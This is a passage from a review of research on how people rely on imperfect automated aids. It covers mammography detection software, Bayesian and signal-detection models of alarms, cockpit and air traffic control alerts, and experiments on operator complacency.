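Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers adjust to the share of cancers they *expect* the machine to miss. Their readers knew the ImageChecker as a sensitive tool and may have treated its silence accordingly. If so, the fixed-reader forecast should work reasonably well for a change that nobody notices. The trial's conditional miss rates with prompts were 12.4% and 59.4%. Applied to a machine that misses two thirds of the cancers, they predict a sensitivity of 56% for Study 1, not far from the 52% that the researchers observed. (This calculation isn't in the paper, and the agreement may be partly luck, because the two sets contained different cancers.)

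If readers do respond to the error rate they expect, those who don't know that the computer has become less accurate may keep relying on it as much as before. The experiments do not establish this, but a third group of readers, warned that the computer would miss two cancers in three, would have tested it directly.

In their later handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues consider adding invented cases with missing marks to readers' normal work, just often enough to remind them how the computer fails. They expect this to be controversial. They also doubt that readers should ignore the absence of marks altogether, since it carries information, and suggest that a rule giving it roughly the right weight might be better.

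### Two ways to miss an unmarked cancer

The 2004 paper proposes two explanations for the extra misses, which correspond to complacency and automation bias as defined earlier. A reader who sees no marks may stop searching before she reaches the cancer. Or she may find the abnormality but decide it is harmless because the computer has not marked it.

The second explanation has better evidence. Observers who sat with readers during the trial and in everyday screening saw some of them use missing prompts in this way. In the trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when reading without prompts also tended to move towards "no recall" when they had prompts. By 2005 Alberdi and colleagues considered the shortened search plausible, but said they had found no evidence of it in the trial or the follow-up studies.

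However, a later analysis, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), used the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked and rated each suspicious spot. It covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, which contained 82 separate cancerous features. When the machine had not correctly marked a feature, readers using prompts were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark it than readers without them, and 3.7 points less likely to rate it suspicious. When the machine had marked it, they were 1.6 points more likely to mark it and 2.0 points more likely to rate it suspicious. Averaged over all the features, neither change was significant.

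Readers marked the unprompted features less often, which suggests that some readers never noticed them. If readers had noticed the features but judged them less suspicious, they might still have marked them and given them lower ratings. But the instructions asked only for features that pointed to cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who saw a feature and dismissed it could reasonably have left it off the form. Eye-movement recordings would distinguish between these explanations better than paper forms.

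Prompts also made readers more suspicious of the marked areas, including harmless ones. When Alberdi presented these results at a conference in Barcelona, a radiologist who regularly used such software disputed that this was a side effect. "That is exactly what CAD is for," he said, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. If clinicians see the tool as he does, it seems unrealistic to expect them to treat a mark as evidence of cancer but ignore the absence of one.

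### Could the readers have been more cautious anyway?

The researchers could not assign readers to the two studies at random, because they only thought of Study 2 after seeing the results of Study 1. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with only 6 of the 19 in Study 2. If the extra radiologists made any difference, they should have helped the prompted group.

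A more awkward possibility is that the readers in Study 1 happened to be more reluctant to recall anyone. They recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers the machine had marked correctly. With the six doubtful cancers removed, the odds of a recall were between 1.7 and 2.4 times higher without prompts in all five categories. More reluctant readers would produce much the same pattern as prompts that made everyone more reluctant, and the results of the two studies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. All the Study 1 readers and 11 of the Study 2 readers had taken part in the trial, so their earlier recall rates without prompts could have helped to settle the matter, but the paper does not compare them.

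Studies that test the same reader in both conditions avoid this problem. The reanalyses of the trial do this, and their effects are in the same direction but much smaller. The handbook chapter also describes an experiment by Taplin's group, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without a detection aid. With the aid, they were more sensitive to visible cancers it had marked and less sensitive to those it had not. The choice of readers alone therefore probably does not explain the British result, but the size of the effect in Study 1 remains doubtful.

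Another weakness is that only five unmarked cancers were left after the exclusions, so the comparison of 33% with 54% depends on five mammograms, however many people read them. Half the women in the set had cancer, and readers may treat an unmarked image differently in a clinic where nearly every woman is healthy. The high proportion of cancers cannot explain the difference between the two studies, however, because both used the same cases.

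Evidence from a more realistic mix of cases is less alarming but inconclusive. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, used about 10,000 old screening mammograms and a later version of the ImageChecker. The eight readers had trained with the tool for two months, on sets in which the share of cancers gradually fell to 5%. They recalled 29 (15%) of the 193 women whose cancers had no correctly placed prompt, and Gilbert and colleagues conclude that missing prompts had not misled them. The recall rate is low, but most of these cancers were found years after the mammogram, and many may not have been visible on it. Without knowing how many of these women the same readers would have recalled unaided, we can't tell whether the missing prompts did a good deal of harm or none. *Single reading with computer-aided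 detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with such a tool could be an alternative to two readers. That could be true even if the tool did some harm on unmarked cancers, provided that its marks helped enough on other cases.

### Opposite effects in one average

The trial's null result was still unexplained. Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference between more and less able readers and found no evidence of one. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues returned to the question and analysed the reader and the cancer together.

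They described each cancer by its difficulty, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because all 50 readers had recalled them. They described each reader by her discriminating ability, which is her sensitivity plus her specificity minus one, also measured without prompts. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

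They then fitted two regression models, one with prompts and one without, to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gave the impact of the prompts at each combination of reader and cancer. A computer procedure added a term to a model only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Prompts helped at some combinations and did harm at others. The largest estimated gain in the chance of recall was from 66% to 75%, for a slightly below-average reader and a fairly easy cancer. The largest loss was from 74% to 51%, for the best reader and a cancer that half the readers missed.

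The researchers used the map to divide the readers into 44 less discriminating and 6 highly discriminating ones, and the cancers into 45 easy and 15 difficult ones. In the readers' actual decisions with prompts, the less discriminating group's sensitivity to easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), and the highly discriminating group's sensitivity to difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

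Such different numbers can nearly cancel because the groups differ greatly in size. The 44 readers made almost 2,000 decisions about easy cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 32 more recalls. The six made only about 90 decisions about difficult cancers, so a loss of 14.5 points is about 13 fewer. The difference is 19 decisions, close to the net gain of 18 in the earlier count of changed minds. That is 0.6 of a percentage point over nearly 3,000 decisions, too small to distinguish from zero in this trial.

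The average therefore depends on the mix of readers and cancers. Assuming prompts had no effect on the other combinations, a clinic with the trial's mix of cancers would gain about 1.2 points of sensitivity if all its readers were like the 44, and lose about 3.6 if all were like the six.

The better readers, who did worse with the computer, had more to lose on the difficult cancers. Unaided, they recalled 40% of them, while the other readers recalled only 29%. The computer was little help on these cancers because it marked just 4 of the 15. A skilled reader who found one of the other 11 and then treated the missing mark as evidence against cancer would have reversed a correct decision. This explanation fits the results of Study 1, but the 2013 analysis does not confirm it. When the researchers looked separately at cancers with correct and incorrect prompts, they found no significant effect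 in either group.

The 14.5-point estimate is uncertain and may be too high. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest, which tends to exaggerate them, and only six readers fell above the line. Those six also qualified by doing well without prompts. Some of them were probably lucky in those sessions and would have done worse the next time with or without a machine (regression to the mean). Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was unimportant here because readers' overall ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But if the six readers' lead on difficult cancers had been pure luck, losing it would account for about 11 of the 14.5 points.

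The 2008 analysis of individual features guards against this by measuring both reader ability and feature difficulty over all the sessions, with and without prompts. Correct prompts still helped the less effective readers, but the most effective 10% to 20% missed more features of moderate difficulty with them than without. The computer had marked these features correctly, so missing marks cannot explain the extra misses. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract these readers, or that the readers see so many false marks that they learn to treat a mark on a doubtful spot as a reason for *less* suspicion. Both analyses use the same 50 readers, so the finding that prompts harm the best readers' performance still needs to be tested on new ones.

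## Alarm thresholds in cockpits and air traffic control

The readers in the British experiments seem to have adjusted to the miss rate they expected from their machine. Even a reader who made perfect use of the machine's output would have to behave differently whenever its error rates changed, so this adjustment is not simply a weakness that training could remove. Researchers who study alarms, many of them in aviation, have worked out how such a reader should respond and compared this with what people do.

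### Bayes' rule for alarms and silence

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a target is present once the machine has raised an alarm or stayed silent. It is simplest in odds, the chance that there is a target divided by the chance that there is none:

odds after an alarm = prior odds × hit rate / false-alarm rate

odds after silence = prior odds × miss rate / correct-rejection rate

The hit rate is the machine's sensitivity, and the correct-rejection rate is its specificity. Suppose 6 in 1,000 cases contain a target, and two versions of the machine each flag 90% of them. One version also flags 70% of the target-free cases, and the other flags 10%.

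| Per 1,000 cases | Version that flags 70% of target-free cases | Version that flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the machine misses | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cases it leaves unflagged | 299 | 895 |
| Chance of a target after silence | 2 in 1,000 | 0.7 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a target after an alarm | 8 in 1,000 | 52 in 1,000 |

Both versions miss the same number of targets, but the second leaves three times as many cases unflagged. An unflagged case is therefore a third as likely to contain a target, even though the second version is no better at finding them. With the second version, a rational reader would need stronger evidence of her own before reporting a target in an unflagged case, and weaker evidence in a flagged one.

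Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate how far a person should shift her cutoff for reporting a target in response to an aid. They use signal detection theory, in which she forms an impression of how target-like a case is and reports a target if the impression exceeds the cutoff. Her ability to tell targets from non-targets, written d′, is the distance between her average impressions of them in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means she is guessing. In their example, the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Her best cutoff is −0.693 without the aid, −1.321 after an alarm and 0.313 after silence. Her skill and how bad each mistake is affect where the cutoffs should be, but the difference in the strength of evidence she should demand after an alarm and after silence depends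 only on the aid's error rates.

The same method works for the two versions in the table. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 2 and, working alone, strikes her best balance when she misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of the other cases. With the first version, she should miss 13% of the targets it flags and 33% of those it does not, or 15% overall. With the second, she should miss 2% of the targets it flags and 54% of those it does not, or 7% overall. Her misses fall by about half, whereas a fixed-reader forecast would predict no change because the machine's miss rate is the same in both versions. She also catches fewer of the targets that the machine misses, so someone who measured only those cases might call her complacent.

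This calculation assumes that the reader's errors and the machine's are independent. If they are correlated, as in the mammogram data, the benefit is smaller. Even with independent errors, Meyer and Kuchar find that a yes-or-no aid often adds little. They estimate the best joint d′ as

√(reader's d′² + aid's d′² − 0.3 × reader's d′ × aid's d′)

Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of about 1.3. But if the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, together they can reach at most about 2.06, so the person hardly improves on the aid.

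Real people usually move their cutoffs in the right direction, but not far enough. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones. Some kept responding to a warning that was unrelated to the state of the system they were watching. There were exceptions, such as an early study in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was very accurate, they seemed to listen less, even though the sound was more informative than the cue. The rational reader is therefore a better guide to the direction of an indirect effect than to its size.

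### Choosing a threshold for two

If people respond to a detection system's error rates, an engineer who adjusts the system also changes their behaviour. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this for aircraft cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm calls an operator to look at a possible problem. They treated the alarm and the operator as two noisy detectors that share some of the same information. Designers usually choose the threshold that is best for the alarm alone, but it is not the best for the pair, because joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

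An invented example shows why workload matters. During a shift with 10 hazards, a low threshold catches 9.5 of them on average and produces 200 false alarms, while a high one catches 8.5 and produces 40. If a missed hazard is as bad as 200 false alarms, the low threshold is better when the alarm is judged without its operator. But if the operator has time to investigate only 60 alarms and cannot tell beforehand which are true, she investigates all 8.5 detected hazards with the high threshold and fewer than three with the low one.

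Radiologists may also need to change their own threshold. Bornefalk (2006), in *Implications of unchanged detection criteria with CAD as second reader of mammograms*, considered the standard procedure, in which the radiologist reads the mammogram first and the computer's marks can then only add recalls. Under very general conditions, the radiologist and computer together perform better if the radiologist applies a stricter criterion on the first look than she would without the computer. Bornefalk fitted the model to a study of 12,860 women and estimated that a stricter criterion would have cut recalls for masses by 15% while lowering sensitivity by about 1.5% in relative terms. For microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), the figures were 7% and 0.2%.

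Bornefalk meant the result to be qualitative, and the value of the trade-off depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. Alberdi and colleagues worried that readers who expect a second look lean towards "no recall" on the first. By Bornefalk's analysis, some shift in that direction is correct, even though readers will then miss some of the cancers that the computer also misses.

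### Do false alarms and misses do separate damage?

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms should make people slower or less willing to act on an alarm, and that misses should make them less willing to relax when no alarm sounds. If so, a designer could work out the effect of each kind of error separately.

In the table above, the version with more false alarms was also less trustworthy when silent, so by Bayes' rule a rational person would rely less on its silence. A fair test must therefore increase false alarms while keeping silence equally trustworthy.

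In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the effects of missed failures and false alarms separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred on 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The fourth group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 safe trials. Both faulty alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

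| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with misses | Alarm with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from safe trials (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Average response time to a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.91 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, people responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). People with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. The checking was not very effective, since they still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They also detected failures significantly less well than people with no alarm.

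Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by joystick errors in the seconds before any failure or alarm, since someone who trusts the alarm's silence can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the joystick. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone alarm, 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The two faulty alarms did not differ significantly, but people with the false-alarm-prone alarm did significantly worse than those with the perfect one, even though the silence of both alarms was equally trustworthy. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, because false alarms reduced both, although misses reduced only reliance.

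The researchers suggest several reasons. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may make an alarm seem generally faulty. Frequent alarms may also disrupt the other task by attracting attention. Or people may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The researchers doubt this last explanation because these participants responded slowly, but it is hard to dismiss because the alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so anyone in that group could expect to need the gauge within seconds.

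Eye movements provide some support. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while flying a simulated drone, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Dixon and colleagues report that a high rate of false alarms in this study drew attention towards the gauges the alarm monitored and away from other tasks.

A later experiment avoided the extreme error rates. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, a rough imitation of luggage screening. Before each image, a red light indicated "threat" or a green light indicated "no threat", and after each decision participants learned whether they had been right. For two groups, red was correct 90% of the time and green either 75% or 95%. For the other two, green was correct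 90% of the time and red either 75% or 95%. The researchers measured how far each light moved people's cutoffs from where they were without one.

How people responded to the green light depended heavily on the reliability of the red light. They relied on green when red was right 95% of the time, but not at all when red was right only 75% of the time, though green was equally accurate in both groups. The reliability of green did not affect how they responded to red. The cause is unlikely to be that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, since every trial had a light and participants received feedback on both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear. In every group, people would have done better by simply following the lights.

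These results make it hard to predict how people will react when someone lowers a machine's alarm threshold. Fewer misses should make people more willing to rely on the machine when it gives no alarm, but the extra false alarms may make them less willing. If the false alarms have the larger effect, people will check the cases without alarms more carefully and catch more of what the machine misses, but they will do somewhat worse at their other work.

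### Student pilots and a traffic display

A cockpit display of traffic information shows a pilot the aircraft nearby and can warn of those on course to come too close. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots use a simplified version while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three nautical miles. The first experiment used an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alarms per session of 80 aircraft. The second used 12 new pilots and a lower alert threshold, which gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

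The second group did better than the first, contrary to the argument about overloaded operators. Their d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first group, and their average tracking error was 245, compared with 274. They were no slower overall, though the extra false alarms slowed them when the tracking task was easy. Wickens and Colcombe interpret the better tracking as a sign that pilots relied more on the alerts, since they had fewer misses to worry about and could look away from the traffic display.

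The gain in detection is too large for the alert alone to explain. The second alert was slightly better at telling conflicts from other traffic, with a d′ of 1.54 against 1.33. Even if the first group ignored their alert entirely, so that 1.89 was their unaided ability, Meyer and Kuchar's formula predicts that equally able pilots making perfect use of the second alert would have reached only about 2.25. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see how a conflict developed, but admit that the improvement remains "somewhat unexplained". With only 12 people in each group, the second may have happened to contain better pilots.

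The tracking result is also doubtful. Colcombe's 2006 dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, reports four experiments on alerts in the same kind of display and concludes that higher false-alarm rates worsened performance on the other task, including tracking.

About 72% of the alerts in the second cockpit experiment were true, compared with 56% in the gauge experiment for the alarm that sounded on most safe trials. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to much lower thresholds or to real flights, where conflicts are far rarer. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that when dangers are rare, most warnings are often false even if the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

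### Looking for the cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may come to ignore true ones or respond to them late, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Air traffic control seems a likely place for it because many conflict alerts turn out to be unnecessary. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to true alerts and no slower to do so. They also had no more losses of separation between aircraft. The cry-wolf effect, in which people learn to ignore alerts because many are false, therefore appeared to be absent. Controllers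 had often acted before the alert sounded.

The Federal Aviation Administration study *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts in en route airspace, between airports, or to 44% of those near airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, so these figures do not necessarily indicate poor compliance. About a third of all the conflict alerts ended so quickly that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

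Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. Their estimate is higher than the 47% in the later study partly because it counts as unnecessary the alerts that were correct by the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. They warned that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitise controllers, though their data do not show that this happened.

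Controllers differ from the students in the laboratory because watching traffic is their main task, and they can usually see a conflict coming without the alert. *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, by the same researchers (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), adds that controllers who wait for an alert sometimes delay acting until they know more, so a slow response need not mean distrust. Where people find most dangers before the system does, its false-alarm rate has less chance to affect them, and a fixed-reader forecast, which assumes that people's own error rates stay the same, should be fairly reliable.

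The field results are less reassuring about conflicts the controller has overlooked, which are the ones the alert is meant to catch, because a sample of 497 alerts probably contains very few of them. There are also only five false-alarm rates to compare, one per facility, and facilities with more false alerts may differ in other ways, such as how busy they are. The study suggests that a large cry-wolf effect is unlikely in ordinary work, but a tired controller who has missed a conflict might still dismiss the alert.

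False alerts might also reduce trust in other alarms. Controllers may disregard alerts more generally if frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as other warnings, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace.

### Graded alarms

Lowering the threshold of an ordinary alarm adds weak warnings that operators can't tell from strong ones. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe how operators who get many false alarms may ignore alarms, which is dangerous, or check every one, which takes time from their other work. A graded or "likelihood" alarm has two or more thresholds and gives a different signal for each, such as amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. By Bayes' rule, each signal has its own odds of indicating a real danger, so a rational operator can respond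 quickly to red and leave amber until she has a moment.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to their mental load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarms improved monitoring when tracking was difficult but did not improve tracking.

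Wickens and Colcombe also gave their student pilots a three-level alert and found no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots tracked slightly worse with it than with the plain alert (an average error of 282 versus 265). In the second, it made pilots less accurate when tracking was difficult.

One possible reason is that the strongest graded signal gave pilots almost no more certainty than a plain alert, and they also had to interpret an ambiguous middle signal. In the first experiment, 78% of the plain alerts were true, compared with 81% of the top-level graded ones. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. These experiments provide little evidence about graded alarms whose top level is nearly always right.

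Adding stages to an alarm may help people make better decisions. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared a plain alarm with three-stage and four-stage versions. Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with the plain alarm.

Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended graded alerts for air traffic control, which would become more conspicuous as a situation became more urgent. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) tested a tool with red and yellow alerts for predicted conflicts on eight controllers in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*. The controllers found the many yellow alerts produced by the older algorithm a nuisance and a distraction. Technical faults had made the tool less reliable than intended, which may have made matters worse. The researchers expected a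 version with only red alerts to be useful and acceptable, but the controllers still wanted some information about near-conflicts. The researchers suggested showing a limited number of these.

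## Operators watching automation that seldom fails

Air traffic controllers watch the traffic themselves and usually see a conflict before the alert sounds. On a modern flight deck, or in a car that steers itself, the machine does the routine work while the person watches for failures and may wait a long time for one. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people notice such failures, mostly using desktop flight simulations in which software handles one of several tasks and occasionally fails.

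### The engine monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments with 40 people. In the first, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at a set level. Software handled a third task, monitoring the engine gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, with 24 participants.

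Operators watched four gauges, and 16 times in each 10-minute block a pointer moved away from the middle of its scale. Normally the software lit a red warning light and corrected the malfunction within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the operator had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Reliability means the share of malfunctions that the software caught. For half of the constant-reliability group, the software caught 87.5% in every block, which left two for the operator. For the other half, it caught 56.25%, which left seven. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

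People were about equally bad at catching the software's failures whether its reliability was a constant 87.5% or a constant 56.25%, with no significant difference between the two groups. Alternating the reliability made a large difference. People with alternating reliability started out similar to those with constant reliability, but from the second block onwards they caught significantly more failures. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while people with constant reliability continued to catch few.

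The software corrected every malfunction it detected, so a is zero in the equation of the 2003 mammogram model, and the joint miss rate is b·m, where b is the operators' miss rate on the software's failures and m is the software's miss rate. If b really was the same at both constant reliability levels, the fixed-reader forecast would be right about the step from 56.25% to 87.5%, and joint misses would fall by 71%, as the software's did. But the forecast is wrong about the effect of keeping reliability constant. The alternating software missed 28% of malfunctions on average, the same as the two constant versions taken together, yet its operators had a much lower b. Testing the software alone and reporting its average reliability would have given no reason to expect this difference.

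The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way. Practice at catching failures is a less likely explanation, because people with the constant 56.25% software had seven failures to catch in every block, compared with an average of four and a half for the alternating group, and still did worse. The finding about the level of reliability is much less secure than the one about constancy, because it probably rests on a comparison of two groups of only about six people each.

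For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without changing the other tasks. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating group. In Parasuraman and colleagues' second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whatever the software's reliability.

### Closer to perfect

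Real automation is usually far more reliable than 87.5%, and later studies moved toward higher reliability. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave 65 engineering students a newer version of the same simulation. A red light now warned of a malfunction, and the student had to find the right gauge and reset it. The light gave no false alarms but missed one to five of the 16 malfunctions in each block. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a paper on the same experiment, also reports how many of the missed malfunctions the students caught themselves.

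| | No alarm | 68.75% reliable | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions per block with no warning | 16 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of these that people caught | 73% | 75% | 71% | 58% | 51% |
| Share of all malfunctions caught by person or alarm together | 73% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Reliability as people estimated it | – | 67% | 72% | 80% | 87% |

The third row of figures is the one that matters for the engine, and in that row every alarm was clearly better than no alarm. The second row suggests that people got worse at catching malfunctions the alarm missed as the alarm improved, though the differences between the four alarm groups were not significant in either row. The test was weak for the best alarm because 13 people met only three unannounced malfunctions each, so the 51% is 20 catches out of 39.

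If the decline in operators' performance is real, it offset some of the benefit of a more reliable alarm. With the least reliable alarm, the alarm and the operator both missed 7.9% of malfunctions. With the most reliable alarm, that share would have been 1.6% if operators had performed equally well with both alarms. It was actually 3.0%, so the improvement was about three quarters of what would have been expected.

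Eye tracking showed that students with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time on the gauges throughout. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges more and more over the half hour, much as those without an alarm did, but the increase came only while the alarm was silent. This group's joystick error rose from 118 to 127, while every other group's fell. Onnasch and colleagues connect this with Wickens and Dixon's 2007 meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which joint performance rose with reliability but dropped below unaided performance when reliability was under about 70%. The 68.75% reliable alarm still helped students a good deal with the gauges, but they paid less attention to the joystick.

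In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested people on even more reliable systems. According to Onnasch and colleagues, the systems were 87%, 98% and 99.7% reliable, and each of the three sessions lasted about 100 minutes. People with more reliable systems caught fewer of the failures and responded to them more slowly. More demanding displays also made monitoring worse. Onnasch and colleagues say that time on the task had no effect, but Bailey and Scerbo report that monitoring declined as people got used to the system. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, seems to cover the same two studies. It describes a continuing decline with highly reliable systems, and poorer monitoring among people who trusted automation more.

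A more reliable system can leave fewer malfunctions undetected even if its operator is less vigilant. Out of 1,000 malfunctions, the three systems would miss 130, 20 and 3. An operator with the 87% system would have to catch about 98% of its failures to do as well as an operator who caught none of the 99.7% system's failures. If failures are isolated and about equally harmful, even a severe loss of vigilance does little harm. It does much more harm if the whole system can stop working at once, as in the last 20 minutes of the engine-monitor experiment, or if the rare failures are the dangerous ones.

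The most extreme case is *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), in which 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of people identified the miss, and 67% identified the false alarm. Nobody used a less reliable version, so the study can't show how much the near-perfect record contributed to people overlooking these errors. Some people might have overlooked the same miss even if the automation had made twenty others.

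People who noticed the errors trusted the automation less afterwards, while people who didn't notice them trusted it more. Someone who misses an error because she looks too seldom therefore doesn't learn from it, and her increased trust may lead her to look even less. Those who detected the errors had also looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often. People who caught the false alarm had more complex patterns of eye movement in the two minutes around it, but half of that period came after the error, so noticing it may have caused the difference.

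### Is it a mistake to stop looking?

Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 people on a similar simulation, define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. By this definition, anyone who misses a failure is complacent, whatever an experiment finds. Parasuraman and colleagues quote a stricter definition from the US aviation reporting system, "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", which requires evidence that the assumption was unjustified.

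Critics of the complacency research say that this evidence is usually missing, since looking at a gauge takes time from flying and some reduction in checking is reasonable. A small model with invented numbers shows how large that reduction can be. An operator glances at the gauges at random moments, a malfunction stays visible for 10 seconds, and catching one is worth what 60 glances cost her in the other tasks. If she makes x glances per 10-minute block, her chance of missing any one malfunction is e^(−x/60). If the software leaves n malfunctions per block for her to find, the net value of her looking, counted in glances, is

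60n·(1 − e^(−x/60)) − x

which is largest when e^(−x/60) = 1/n. With seven failures per block she should look about 117 times, or every five seconds, and will catch six of the seven. With two failures she should look about 42 times, or every 14 seconds, and will catch one of the two. With one or fewer she shouldn't look at all.

The operator's detection rate has dropped from 86% to 50%, though she has made no mistake. She has shifted all the attention freed by the better software to flying and managing fuel, so she and the software still jointly miss one malfunction per block. A forecast that assumed her detection rate would stay the same would have predicted a 71% reduction in joint misses.

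The answer depends on details such as the timing of her glances. If she spaces them evenly, one every 10 seconds catches every failure, and that rate is best whether there are seven failures or two. She should stop looking only when failures drop below one per block, and then she should stop completely. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* likewise concluded, using its own cost function for a flight simulation, that the best sampling strategy was the same regardless of reliability. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that real operators might also make an all-or-nothing choice about whether to rely on a machine, which would explain why the difference between 56.25% and 87.5% reliability had so little effect in the 1993 experiment.

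*A Sampling Model* applied its cost function to published data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but improved over time. The paper takes the improvement as evidence against complacency, which should get worse as trust builds. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because people were also getting better at the simulation, and practice could have hidden a slow loss of vigilance.

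By contrast, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. The strongest support for this view in the engine-monitor experiments comes from a result the researchers reported mainly as a check. People with alternating reliability caught far more failures and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. If looking at the gauges less had been a sensible way to save attention for the other tasks, the constant-reliability group should have done better at them. The students with the most reliable alarms did not track better either, although they looked at the joystick task more than anyone else. In the last block, their tracking errors were 128 and 130, compared with 125 for students with no alarm.

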